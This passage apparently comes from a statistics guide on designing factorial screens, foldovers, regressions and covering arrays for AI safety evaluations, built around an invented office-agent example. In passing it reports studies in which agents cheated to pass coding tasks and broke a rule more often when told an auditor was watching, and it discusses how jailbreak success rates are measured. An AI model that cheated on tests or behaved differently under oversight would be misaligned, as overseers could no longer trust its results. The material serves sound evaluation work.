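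Scores averaged over repeated runs can also look more stable than they are. Gautam and colleagues ran each test ten times and compared the averages of smaller numbers of runs with the average of all ten. For the safe targets, the typical gap shrank from 8.3 points on a 100-point scale with one run to 0.9 with nine, and they conclude that scores stabilise within about a point. But the two averages have to be close because the nine runs are among the ten. If the runs are independent and roughly normal, a gap of 8.3 points for one run implies a standard error of about 3.5 points for the average of ten. The difference between two such models would have a standard error of about 5 points, as large as the smallest differences Gautam and colleagues wanted to use to choose between models.

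### Judges in a screen

A judge's overall strictness was the largest source of variation in the AILuminate study, and it cancels out of a screen as long as the same judges score both levels of every factor. Gautam and colleagues expect similar cancellation when they compare two target models, since their better judges disagreed mostly about absolute levels and kept the same order, but they did not measure how much of the judge's contribution cancels. The auditor's contribution does not cancel, because a more forceful auditor changes both how the targets behave and the size of the difference between them. A simulated user for the office agent would need to be handled as carefully as the scenarios.

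The component that matters to a screen is the interaction between configuration and judge. Messing's analysis does not estimate the corresponding term, between the model under test and the judge, but Anand's does. Anand had 42 combinations of model and prompt scored by nine judges on a scale from 0 to 5. With one judge and unlimited questions, every other error averages away and G approaches

σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge))

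where a system is a combination of model and prompt. On questions from MT-Bench this ceiling was 0.600. It rose to 0.798 when Anand kept only the six current judges and dropped three others, one of them deliberately weak. More questions could not raise it in either case.

How judges score can matter more than how many there are. When judges compared two answers side by side instead of grading each alone, the ceiling rose to 0.986, but an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when it was shown first than when it was shown second. An evaluator who compares transcripts from a factor's two levels this way should therefore show each pair in both orders.

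For a factor in a screen, the same logic sets a floor under the standard error. Suppose a pilot suggests that the goal's effect varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 10 points and between judges with one of 4 points. If the three-way interaction is negligible, then with S scenarios, J judges and N samples the standard error in points is roughly

√(10²/S + 4²/J + 10,000 × 4v/N)

where v is the average of p(1 − p), as in the sample-size formula. With 800 samples, the options are:

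| Scenarios | Judges | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5.4 points |
| 40 | 1 | 4.7 points |
| 10 | 4 | 4.2 points |
| 40 | 4 | 3.2 points |

Here the effect varies less between judges than between scenarios, but adding three judges still helps more than adding 30 scenarios because the screen starts with only one judge.

A study can divide its transcripts among four judges, so using four need not take more judge calls than using one. Zhu and colleagues tested this approach by sampling five responses per scenario and rotating five judges through them. The resulting ranking had the same top model as the full panel's ranking in 80% of trials. The top model matched in 73% of trials when all five judges scored a single response, which takes the same number of judge calls, and in 49% when one judge scored all five responses. The comparison uses the panel's average as the standard, so it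 would not reveal a bias that all five judges share.

In the office agent's screen, each of the four judges could take ten of the 40 scenarios and score them in all eight configurations. Each judge's strictness then cancels when the configurations are compared. If one judge instead scored all the transcripts with the shell and another scored all those without it, the difference in their strictness would be completely aliased with the effect of the shell.

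## Analysing a screen and following it up

Suppose the evaluator runs the office agent's eight-configuration fraction with 100 samples per configuration and gets these invented results:

| Configuration | Factors on | Failures out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, E, F | 3 |
| 2 | A, F, G | 5 |
| 3 | B, E, G | 4 |
| 4 | A, B, D | 21 |
| 5 | C, D, G | 4 |
| 6 | A, C, E | 4 |
| 7 | B, C, F | 5 |
| 8 | All seven | 18 |

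The four configurations with the strongly worded goal (A) average 12%, and the four without it average 4%, so the goal's estimated effect is 8 percentage points. The same subtraction gives 8 points for the shell (B), 7 for memory (D), −1.5 for long context (E) and −0.5 each for C, F and G. The evaluator must then decide which estimates exceed the noise and what the large ones mean.

### Half-normal plots and Lenth's method

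If no factor had any effect, the seven estimates would behave like random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. A half-normal plot, which Cuthbert Daniel introduced, compares the estimates with that pattern. The evaluator sorts the estimates by absolute value and plots each against the value expected at its rank. Inactive effects fall near a straight line from the origin, and active ones stand well above it. NIST's *Half-normal probability plot* recommends ignoring the signs because they depend only on which level the evaluator calls +.

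| Effect | Size in points | Expected value at that rank, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| C, F and G | 0.5 each | 0.09, 0.27 and 0.46 |
| E | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| D | 7 | 0.92 |
| A and B | 8 each | 1.24 and 1.80 |

A line from the origin through E would reach about 2 points at D's position and 4 at the last position. The estimates for A, B and D are far above this line.

Two people may draw the line differently when the gap is less obvious, so analysts usually add a numerical rule. Grömping (2015), in *Augmented Half Normal Effects Plots*, describes Lenth's method as one of the most widely used. It estimates the standard error from the small effects:

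1. The median size of all seven effects is 1.5. Multiplying it by 1.5 gives a first estimate of 2.25, because the median size of pure noise is about two-thirds of a standard error.
2. Effects larger than 2.5 × 2.25 = 5.6 are probably real, so the evaluator sets A, B and D aside.
3. The median size of the other four is 0.5. Multiplying it by 1.5 gives the *pseudo standard error*, 0.75.
4. Multiplying this by a value from the t-distribution gives the margin of error. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for the effects plots in Analyze Factorial Design* sets the degrees of freedom to the number of effects divided by three. For seven effects the multiplier is 3.76, and the margin is about 2.8 points.

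The effects of A, B and D exceed the margin. Multipliers from the t-distribution make the method too cautious, and Grömping uses simulated ones instead. In an injection moulding experiment with 15 effects, the simulated multiplier was about 2.16, compared with 2.57 from the t-distribution. That experiment used the same generators as the office agent's 16-configuration design.

### Two measures of noise

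The evaluator can also calculate a standard error from the repeated samples. With the observed rates, the formula 2√(v/N) gives 1.9 points, so an effect must exceed about 3.6 points to be significant at the 5% level. The effects of A, B and D pass this test too.

The binomial standard error measures variation between repeated samples of the same configuration, while Lenth's method measures the spread of the small effects, which also includes anything that differs from one configuration to the next. If the evaluator sets up configuration 6 wrongly and its failure rate rises by 12 points, all seven estimates shift by 3 points. The binomial standard error hardly changes, because all 100 samples share the mistake.

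A pseudo standard error far above the binomial one therefore has two likely explanations. One is variation between configurations that the repeats did not capture. Grömping recalls an industrial experiment in which the engineers thought one source of variation was negligible and did not reset it for each repeat. That source turned out to be very strong, and the experiment produced no useful results. The other explanation is that many factors have small real effects, which violates the sparsity assumption. Grömping reanalysed a test of five antiviral drugs in 16 combinations, each repeated once. Six effects were significant at the 5% level when the repeats were used to estimate error, but Lenth's original method found only three. Since all five drugs were known to work to some extent, Grömping thought many small effects were the more likely explanation.

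Here the pseudo standard error, 0.75, is smaller than the binomial standard error, 1.9. The difference could easily be due to chance, because the pseudo standard error is based on only four small effects. If the binomial figure is right, four inactive effects would all fall within 1.5 points of zero about one time in nine. Giving every configuration the same mix of easy and hard scenarios could also make the binomial figure too large. The evaluator should use the larger value unless there is evidence of a cause like this.

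Lenth's method also assumes that the estimates are independent and have the same variance (JMP, *Statistical Details for Lenth's Pseudo-Standard Error*, 2026). The office agent's estimates have equal variances, but the errors for A and B have a correlation of about 0.4, because outcomes vary more in the two configurations where both are on. The margin of 2.8 points is therefore approximate.

### Memory, or the goal and shell together

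Passing both tests shows that something in D's column has an effect, but it may not be memory, because the column also contains the interactions AB, CG and EF. Effect heredity helps to rank these explanations. Weak heredity, used earlier for Plackett-Burman designs and in *The use of cross validation in the analysis of designed experiments* (2025), requires at least one of an interaction's factors to have a main effect. Strong heredity, as *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) defines it, requires both factors to have one.

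Since A and B have large estimates and C, E, F and G do not, AB is more plausible than CG or EF under either rule. The results could therefore also mean that the goal and shell interact and memory has no effect. But the evaluator cannot use the rules to decide between this reading and a main effect of memory, or to rule out an interaction of memory with the goal or with the shell.

Strong heredity can also be wrong. In NIST's example, an experiment on defective springs, the most important effects were X1, the interaction of X1 with X3, and X2. X3 had no important main effect, so a search that assumed strong heredity would have missed the interaction, which was the second-largest effect.

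### Running the foldover

A *full foldover* is a second batch with every sign reversed. The first configuration had D, E and F on, so its partner has A, B, C and G on. Reversing both factors in a pair leaves the sign of their interaction unchanged, so D = AB in the first batch becomes D = −AB in the second. The D column then estimates:

- First batch: D + (AB + CG + EF) = 7
- Foldover: D − (AB + CG + EF) = −8

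Half the sum is −0.5, the main effect of memory. Half the difference is 7.5, the total of the three interactions. Suppose the eight new configurations, in the order of their partners, had 22, 4, 5, 4, 19, 4, 3 and 3 failures. The full results in points would be:

| Column | First batch | Foldover | Main effect | Interactions in the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8.5 | 8.25 | −0.25 |
| B | 8 | 8.5 | 8.25 | −0.25 |
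| C | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| D | 7 | −8 | −0.5 | 7.5 |
| E | −1.5 | −1.0 | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| F | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| G | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

With 1,600 samples, the standard error of the last two columns is about 1.3 points. Memory has no detectable effect, and the goal and shell interact. The 7.5-point estimate still includes the CG and EF interactions, because the combined 16 configurations have resolution IV, but the heredity principle now makes AB by far the most likely source. *Powerful Foldover Designs* (Stallrich, Singh and colleagues, 2025) notes that definitive screening designs use the same reversal to keep main effects clear of interactions.

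A full foldover does not help every design. Li and Lin (2003), in *Optimal Foldover Plans for Two-Level Fractional Factorial Designs*, searched for the best reversals for designs with 16 and 32 configurations, and improved on the full foldover in 52 of 77 cases. For the office agent's 16-configuration design, reversing every sign only produces the same 16 configurations in a different order. Reversing one factor separates that factor's interactions from all the others. If the evaluator reverses only A, the interaction between goal and shell no longer shares a column with CE or FG. Working in two stages still leaves 15 of the 21 interactions aliased with one another in the combined 32 configurations, while the best 32-configuration design planned from the start aliases only six.

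The two batches run at different times, so the analysis should treat them as blocks. Blocking does not correct for a change in a factor's effect. Suppose the provider fixes the failure before the foldover, so that all eight new configurations fail 4% of the time. The foldover's estimates would be zero, and the combined analysis would show main effects of about 4 points for A, B and D and interactions of about 4 points for each pair. A failure that needs the goal, shell and memory all on would produce the same results without any change to the model. Rerunning configuration 4 alongside the foldover would distinguish these explanations, because it would still fail about 20% of the time if the model had not changed.

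### Smaller and fuller follow-ups

An evaluator who only needs to interpret the three large effects can do so by testing three new configurations. Each has two of the suspected factors on and the third off, with the remaining factors at their usual deployment settings.

| Explanation | Goal and shell, no memory | Goal and memory, no shell | Shell and memory, no goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and shell interact | 20% | 4% | 4% |
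| Goal and memory interact | 4% | 20% | 4% |
| Shell and memory interact | 4% | 4% | 20% |
| Failure needs all three | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Three separate effects | About 12% | About 12% | About 12% |

At the earlier prices of $150 per configuration and $1 per sample, three configurations with 100 samples each cost $750. Rerunning configuration 4 to check for changes over time brings the total to $1,000, half the $2,000 cost of the foldover. However, the targeted configurations provide less information about the other four factors. For example, unlike the foldover, they don't check whether an interaction has hidden a main effect of untrusted text.

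A full factorial in the goal, shell and memory also has eight configurations and costs $2,000. It estimates every interaction among the three factors without aliasing. Its estimates don't rely on data from the first screen, so the evaluator can run it on new scenarios. But it assumes that the first screen chose the right factors. For the office agent, the targeted set is the best first step, since the estimates for C, E, F and G are small. The foldover is better when several factors are borderline, and the full factorial is better when a deployment decision depends on exactly how the surviving factors combine.

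### Logistic regression

Subtracting averages works well for balanced data, but evaluators often use logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes. It models the log-odds of failure as a sum:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β(A)x(A) + β(B)x(B) + … + β(G)x(G)

Each x is −1 or +1, so moving a factor from − to + multiplies the odds by e^(2β). *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026), a study of manipulative prompts, uses this coding. It also clusters its standard errors by test item, because answers to the same item may be correlated. Mixed models can also handle this correlation.

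In the office agent's first batch, the goal and the shell each multiply the odds of failure by 2.6, and memory doubles them. Changing the scale does not remove the aliasing. The columns for D and AB are identical, so a model with terms for A, B and D fits exactly as well as one with A, B and AB, and no measure of fit can distinguish them.

Reports should give the raw rates alongside an odds ratio. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave agents coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A scripted teammate admitted to cheating, reported the problem honestly or said nothing. The admission raised the cheating rate from 62.9% to 66.2%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.2, but the regression gave an odds ratio of 1.96. The regression compares agents running the same model, so models that always or never cheated don't affect its estimate.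 DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 78.3% to 98.3%, while the two Claude models never cheated.

### Separation and Firth's method

Logistic regression can't give a finite estimate of a factor's effect when all the failures occur at one level of that factor, a problem called *separation*. Suppose 12 of 400 samples with the shell fail and none of the 400 without it do. Raising the shell's coefficient always improves the fit, so the software may stop at some enormous coefficient with an even larger standard error and report a p-value near 1. An evaluator who sorted the factors by p-value would then drop the shell, although chance would put all 12 failures at the same level only about once in 2,000 screens.

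Removing the problem factor from the regression can be just as harmful, because in a safety screen the factor that predicts failures almost perfectly is the one the evaluator is looking for. *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of reasoning and biased outputs, left out a label that caused a milder form of separation. That was reasonable because the other coefficients were the ones of interest and stayed stable.

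Firth's method adds a penalty to the quantity that the regression maximises:

log-likelihood + ½ log |I(β)|

Here |I(β)| is the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. The determinant falls towards zero as a coefficient goes to infinity, so the penalty keeps the estimate finite. With a single two-level factor, the method amounts to adding half a failure and half a success to each level. The shell's odds ratio becomes (12.5/388.5)/(0.5/400.5), or about 26. This value is very uncertain, and the evaluator should test it with a penalised likelihood-ratio test, as did Ozer and colleagues, who had preregistered Firth's method as a fallback in case of separation.

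The penalty also pulls predicted rates towards 50%. In this example, the average predicted failure rate is 1.6%, while the observed rate is 1.5%. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) describes a correction that adjusts the intercept until the two match. When samples share scenarios, the evaluator needs a version of the penalty for correlated data, such as the one in *Jeffreys-Type Penalized GEE for Correlated Binary Data with an Odds-Ratio Parameterization* (2026). In that paper's simulations of complete separation, the method detected the responsible variable every time.

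There is less reason to use Firth's method when the data do not separate. *Comparing Variable Selection and Model Averaging Methods for Logistic Regression* (2025) compared 28 methods and found that Firth's tended to underperform the better ones on data sets without separation. Firth's method also does not resolve aliases. If all the failures came from configurations 4 and 8, A, B and D would all separate the data, and the penalised estimates could not show which was responsible.

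### Deciding which factors to keep

Seven independent tests at the 5% level have a 30% chance of producing at least one false positive when no factor has an effect. Ozer and colleagues used the Holm correction to reduce this risk. It compares the smallest of five p-values with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false positives among the effects declared significant.

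Estimating all seven effects of a balanced screen in one model does not by itself remove the need to correct for multiple comparisons, because each effect is the same difference between averages whether the evaluator estimates them together or separately. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from UK AISI, that a single model needs no correction because it estimates every parameter at once. A Bayesian model does reduce false positives if its prior assumptions pull small effects towards zero.

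Corrections also make real effects easier to miss. With a standard error of 1.9 points, the options for the office agent are:

| Significance level for each factor | Effect needed | Chance of detecting a 5-point effect | Harmless factors kept if all seven are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 points | 92% | 1.4 on average |
| 5% | 3.6 points | 77% | 0.35 |
| 0.7% (5% divided by seven) | 5.0 points | 50% | 0.05 |

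Keeping a harmless factor adds a few configurations to the next stage, which is far less serious than dropping a dangerous one. If dropping a dangerous factor is 50 times as bad, a factor is worth following up whenever it has more than about a 2% chance of being dangerous. Grömping likewise leaves out Lenth's stricter margin for multiple tests, because missing an active effect is the more serious error in screening. A lenient significance level, such as 20%, is therefore sensible for choosing which factors to follow up, and a strict one for the final claims.

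A non-significant result is not enough to call a factor safe. The 95% interval for untrusted text in the first batch runs from about −4.1 to 3.1 points. If the company would not accept a 3-point increase, the evaluator needs more samples before dropping the factor.

The priorities reverse for safeguards, because a company that wrongly concludes that the logging notice prevents failures could come to rely on it. A protective effect therefore needs strong evidence. Tests should also be two-sided, because a safeguard can backfire. Ozer and colleagues predicted that telling agents an auditor would read their chat would reduce forbidden discussion of their tasks, and registered a one-sided test. Instead, the share of agents who broke the rule rose from 3.2% to 6.3%. The one-sided p-value was above 0.99, which on its own would look like no effect.

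### Confirming the result on new data

Factors that survive a screen tend to look less important when the evaluator measures them again, as do configurations chosen for their high failure rates. Chavarro Polania (2026), in *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining*, screened five settings for training a small language model, using 16 of the 32 combinations. In the first two-minute training runs, with one random seed, the schedule for lowering the learning rate (factor E) appeared to raise the prediction error by 0.045. With five seeds per combination, the estimated effect was 0.005 in five-minute runs and −0.001 in ten-minute runs, neither distinguishable from zero. The other four effects remained significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Chavarro Polania concludes that the original effect of E did not replicate, though the longer runs may explain part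 of the change, since all the other effects shrank too.

*Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) chose among agent designs in a discovery stage, then tested the chosen designs on fresh data. The chosen design's success rate was the same as the baseline's for one model and 2.5 points higher for the other, where the lower confidence limit on the difference was −6.7 points. These small tests did not confirm an improvement, but they could not rule one out.

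For the office agent, the evaluator should write down predictions before collecting new data. The combined analysis predicts a failure rate of about 20% with the goal and shell both on, and about 4% with either one off. Testing these three configurations on new scenarios, with memory both on and off, would check both the interaction and the decision to drop memory. The evaluator should recommend removing the shell as a fix only if doing so brings the rate close to 4%.

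### What to report

A report on a screen should state:

- The exact text or code for both levels of every factor, and the full design matrix or the generators with their signs. D = AB and D = −AB lead to opposite conclusions about memory.
- The aliases of every effect it interprets. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) does this for a half-fraction of four factors, and says that its two task seeds are too few for reliable estimates of uncertainty.
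- Any planned configurations that the evaluator did not execute, with the reasons, and the aliases recalculated for those that remain. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* includes a table comparing its registered plan with what the researchers ran.
- The number of samples and failures in each configuration, and how the analysis handled invalid results. Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026), in *Lumen-bench*, a test of harmful tool use, excluded 32 malformed outputs from 194,400 trials instead of counting them as refusals.
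- The number and source of the scenarios, whether every configuration used the same ones, and whether the conclusions extend to other scenarios.
- The judge model, its instructions and its agreement with people. Ozer and colleagues' two judges agreed on 93% of one set of labels, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.52 because few answers had the label.
- Evidence that each factor reached the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the teammate's message in Ozer and colleagues' experiment, so its unchanged cheating rate says nothing about how it would respond to reading one.
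- The scale, significance level, correction for multiple tests and plan for separation, and whether the evaluator chose them before seeing the data.
- The predictions tested on new data and the results, including any effects that failed to reappear.

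## When random sampling or a covering array serves better

A fraction reduces the number of configurations but not the number of samples, so an evaluator with 800 samples for the office agent could instead spread them over all 128 configurations, with six samples in 96 of them and seven in the other 32. The main effects and two-factor interactions would still each have a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, and none would be aliased with another. Memory's estimated effect would differ from zero only by chance, whereas the estimate from the eight-configuration fraction is 8 points.

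### Why more samples per configuration do not help

The formula for an effect's variance, 4v/N, includes the total number of samples but not the number of configurations. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (Chen, 2026) studies the same comparison for experiments in which each unit, such as a patient, receives one combination of treatments. A fraction has more units in each configuration, but this doesn't by itself make the estimated effect more precise, because each configuration also carries more weight in the estimate.

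*Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (Pashley and Bind, 2019) derives the variance of an effect estimated from a fraction. Chen credits Pashley and Bind with proving that this variance equals the full factorial's when every effect is the same for every unit. If the aliased effects vary between units, a fraction's true variance is smaller on average. In one of Chen's simulations it was half the full design's, but the usual formula estimated almost the same variance for both designs, so a researcher would have reported almost equally wide confidence intervals.

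Some fractions also contain configurations that are less variable than those in others. In another simulation, the two half-fractions had variances of 1.4 and 7.9, compared with 4.7 for the full design. An evaluator can benefit from this only if they know beforehand which half is less variable.

The full factorial contains both the fractions with D = AB and those with D = −AB, so the two sets can be compared, which is impossible with a single fraction. As in the foldover, memory's estimated effect has opposite signs in the two sets, which reveals the interaction between goal and shell. Chen turns this comparison into a formal test, which needs at least two samples per configuration. Passing the test does not prove that the aliased effects are zero, and using the test to choose between analyses can make confidence intervals too narrow.

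Losing a configuration matters less in a full factorial. Pashley and Bind describe an experiment with eight combinations, one of which is missing, and drop the combination that differs from the missing one only in the factor of interest. If one of the office agent's 128 configurations crashed, this approach would leave 63 pairs, and the goal's estimated effect would be 7.9 or 8.1 points instead of 8.

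With only six samples per configuration, the evaluator cannot run all 48 scenarios in every configuration, but can divide them among fractions. The 128 configurations also split into eight fractions of 16, each with resolution IV. The evaluator can assign six scenarios to each fraction and run each scenario once in each of that fraction's 16 configurations, which takes 768 samples in total. Every scenario then appears equally often at both levels of every factor, so differences in difficulty between scenarios cancel out of all main effects and two-factor interactions.

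### When configurations are expensive

A fraction is worth using when configurations are expensive. At the earlier prices of $150 per configuration and $1 per sample, 800 samples cost $20,000 in the full factorial and $3,200 in the 16-configuration fraction. If a script could build and check each configuration for $1, the full factorial would be better value at $928 than the fraction at $816.

Agent configurations often take a lot of work to set up. Each may need its own accounts, files and permissions, and somebody has to check that they work. Mistakes are also harder to notice with six samples per configuration than with 50.

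*More Is Not Always Better* shows that testing every combination can be useful when there are few factors. It tested all 32 combinations of five components on 100 questions, using agents built on Llama 3.1 8B. The best combination had only one component and scored 0.284 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the agent with all five scored 0.210. A half-fraction could have missed the best combination, depending on which half the researchers chose. The full factorial still did not establish how the components interact, because a model with all ten two-factor interactions overfitted the 32 results.

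With 20 factors, testing every configuration even once would take more than a million samples, so the evaluator has to leave most combinations untested.

### Drawing configurations at random

If a script can switch every setting, it can configure each sample with a separate coin toss for each factor. This works as easily for 20 factors as for seven. Järviniemi and colleagues randomized their 12 environment features this way.

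Random sampling replaces fixed aliases with small chance correlations. Over 800 samples, the correlation between memory's sign and the product of the goal and shell signs will typically be about ±1/√800, or ±0.035. The 8-point interaction therefore shifts memory's estimated effect by about 0.3 points, and the shift shrinks as samples are added. Random sampling hardly changes the standard error of the goal's effect.

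Drawing 16 configurations at random and taking 50 samples of each would work much worse. The typical correlation would be 1/√16, or 0.25, so the estimate of memory's effect would be off by about 2 points, and taking more samples of the same configurations would not reduce this error. A structured fraction is better when the evaluator can build only a few configurations.

*Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler, 2025) develops a theory of random designs for experiments that combine treatments, such as altering several genes in each cell. The experimenter chooses a "dosage" for each treatment, the probability that a unit receives it. The paper proves that a dosage of 1/2 for every treatment is close to optimal for estimating all the effects up to a chosen order.

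Unequal dosages leave few samples on one side of a comparison. If the office agent had a shell in 90% of samples, estimating the shell's effect to the same precision would take about 2.8 times as many samples as an even split, assuming outcomes vary equally at both levels.

The proof assumes that interactions above the chosen order are zero, that the total size of the effects is limited, that units do not affect one another, and that the noise is independent and normally distributed with constant variance. Failure counts violate the last condition because outcomes vary more at a 20% failure rate than at 4%. Shyamal and colleagues also show that a number of observations proportional to *k* × *p*³ᵏ × ln *p* is enough for *p* treatments with interactions of up to *k* of them. For seven factors and two-factor interactions, this expression is about 458,000, before multiplying by an unspecified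 constant. This worst-case guarantee is far too pessimistic to use for choosing a sample size.

An evaluator may still want to sample factor levels with unequal probabilities if the goal is to predict failures in deployment. Suppose 10% of operators use a strongly worded goal, 30% install a shell, and the two choices are independent. Both then occur in 3% of deployments, and the overall failure rate is about 4.5%. A design that uses both levels of each factor equally often would give an average of 8%. Sampling configurations at their real frequencies estimates the deployment rate directly, but it gives less precise estimates of the effects of factors that are rarely on.

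### Covering arrays

A *covering array* of strength *t* is a set of configurations that includes every combination of levels of any *t* factors at least once. Strength 2 covers all pairs, and strength 3 covers all triples. Software testers use these arrays to look for faults that appear only when certain settings occur together.

*Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to cover all pairs of factor settings. One configuration has every factor on. Each factor is also on in two of the other five configurations, with a different two for each factor. There are ten ways to choose two configurations from five, so six configurations are enough for ten on/off factors. In general, N configurations can cover all pairs for up to C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) factors, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding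 up, so ten configurations are enough for 126 factors.

The office agent also needs six:

| Configuration | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 20% |
| 2 | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | 20% |
| 3 | + | − | − | − | + | + | + | 4% |
| 4 | − | + | − | − | + | − | − | 4% |
| 5 | − | − | + | − | − | + | − | 4% |
| 6 | − | − | − | + | − | − | + | 4% |

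The array includes the dangerous pair, goal and shell, but its results make that pair hard to identify. Both configurations with a high failure rate have goal, shell, untrusted text and memory on, and no other configuration has more than one of them on. The difference in average failure rate between on and off is 10.7 points for each of the four. Any of the six pairs among them could be responsible.

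The evaluator can find the right pair by starting from configuration 2 and turning off one of the four factors at a time. The rate falls to 4% when the goal or the shell is off and stays at 20% when the untrusted text or memory is off. Telling these rates apart reliably takes about 60 samples of each configuration.

An *orthogonal array* is stricter than a covering array because it includes every combination of any *t* factors equally often. The regular fractions in earlier sections are orthogonal arrays, so they are covering arrays too. The office agent's 16-configuration fraction contains every combination of any three factors exactly twice, and this balance also makes it suitable for estimating effects. Covering arrays save the most configurations when there are many factors. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025) reports that 18 is the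 fewest configurations that can cover every combination of any three factors when there are 17 to 20 on/off factors.

Forbidden combinations make a covering array harder to construct. Suppose a long context and a high reasoning budget together exceed the model's token limit. Configurations 1 and 3 combine the two, but deleting them would also remove the only test with both a shell and the logging notice. Serra and colleagues give methods for building arrays that avoid forbidden combinations, a problem that is computationally hard in general.

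### Failures that happen only sometimes

Covering arrays suit ordinary software because a faulty combination usually fails every time, but a language model may fail in only some samples. If a configuration fails 20% of the time, a single sample will miss the failure four times in five. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs 14 samples at a 20% failure rate and 149 at 2%.

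Failures in other configurations also make a single failure hard to interpret. With 14 samples, a configuration with the usual 4% failure rate has a 44% chance of failing at least once, so marking each configuration as passed or failed would often implicate harmless settings. The evaluator has to compare rates instead, which requires as many samples as an ordinary screen.

### Evidence from software and AI systems

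Richard Kuhn and colleagues at NIST have studied how many conditions it takes to trigger a software fault. According to Hiess and Kampel's summary of failure-report analyses, most failures involve at most four to six parameters, depending on the application. This supports testing small combinations, but covering pairs may not be enough. For example, the six-configuration array would miss the problem if an office agent failed only with the goal and shell on and untrusted text off. Faults in conventional programs also don't show how many settings a language model's failures depend on.

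*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) notes that researchers have recently begun to assess language models with combinatorial testing. *TestifAI* (2026) says that such tests in deep learning have aimed for diversity and coverage rather than predicting how interactions affect behaviour.

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how well covering arrays find failures in models that answer questions about images. They altered images in five ways, such as blurring, and questions in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each alteration had four strengths, so pairing an image alteration with a question alteration gave 400 combinations. They tested all 400 on 1,500 questions, so they could work out what any smaller set of tests would have missed.

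The two Qwen models answered some questions correctly under every single alteration. Between 26% and 29% of those questions failed under at least one combination, although fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on them failed. Wan and Wang then compared ways to choose 25 tests per question:

| Choice of tests | Vulnerable questions found |
|---|---|
| Covering arrays for pairs | 53–57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 65–68% |
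| Order learned from other models' results | About 80% |

The arrays probably did worse because many of their tests cover mild alterations. The learned order did best, but it requires complete results from other models. The study concerns robustness, not safety. The models always output the most probable token, and rerunning the failures reproduced about 90% of them, so one sample per test was less of a problem than it would be for the office agent.

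*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a covering array to estimate effects as well. Its tool simulates how automated decisions, such as loan approvals, affect different groups over time. The tool repeats the simulation of each configuration until the average is stable, then fits a regression to rank the settings. According to the paper, 12 configurations can cover all pairs of ten on/off settings, which is twice the minimum. But the regression includes two-factor interactions, so with ten settings it would have 56 terms, far more than 12 configurations can estimate. A 12-configuration Plackett-Burman design would at least keep the main effects separate from one another, and it also covers every triple.

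A covering array also covers only the factors that the evaluator lists. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined what three agent-safety benchmarks leave out. They used a language model to list possible sequences of tool calls and turn them into test cases. Across 12 environments, agents acted unsafely in more than 20% of these cases, even when given safety rules derived from each benchmark. A judge model scored the cases, and this percentage does not estimate how often agents fail in use. Some of the weaknesses, such as an agent silently picking one of several search results, would be hard to express as on/off settings.

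### Combinations that no one tests

A fraction can miss a failure that depends on many settings. Suppose the office agent fails 20% of the time in just one of the 128 configurations and never in the others. With 800 samples, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Chance of testing that configuration | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Full factorial | 100% | 75% |
| Random sampling | 99.8% | 71% |
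| 16-configuration fraction | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Six-configuration covering array | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The main effects would not reveal this failure even in the full factorial, because each would be only about 0.3 points. The evaluator would have to notice one or two failures, read the transcripts and rerun that configuration. An evaluator who already suspects a particular combination can add it to a fraction as an extra configuration.

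### Reporting the spread

An average effect or a single failure rate can hide large differences between configurations. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) make this argument about jailbreaks in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*. Jailbreaks are attempts to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Researchers often report an attack's success rate for only one or a few of its settings. Maple and colleagues want them to report the rate for every setting tested, the best and average rates, and the *union coverage*, which is the share of requests for which at least one setting succeeds.

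One study tested 36 settings of a single attack on the small open model Mistral-7B, using 100 harmful requests. The best setting succeeded on 81% of the requests and the average was about 16%, but every request succeeded under at least one setting. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best setting succeeded on 17% of requests, the average was 2.7%, and 43% of requests succeeded under at least one setting.

Union coverage partly reflects the number of attempts. If a request had the same 5% chance of success under every setting, independently each time, at least one of 36 attempts would succeed 84% of the time. Repeating the best setting 36 times would show how much of the increase comes from extra attempts.

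The highest observed failure rate is also unreliable. If the office agent's evaluator took six samples of each of the 128 configurations, at least one configuration would show a failure rate of 50% or more about 97% of the time, even though no true rate exceeds 20%. The evaluator should retest the highest-scoring configurations before reporting a worst case. Testing only a fraction of the configurations produces fewer extreme rates by chance but may miss the true worst configuration, so the evaluator should report how many combinations remain untested.

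### Choosing a design

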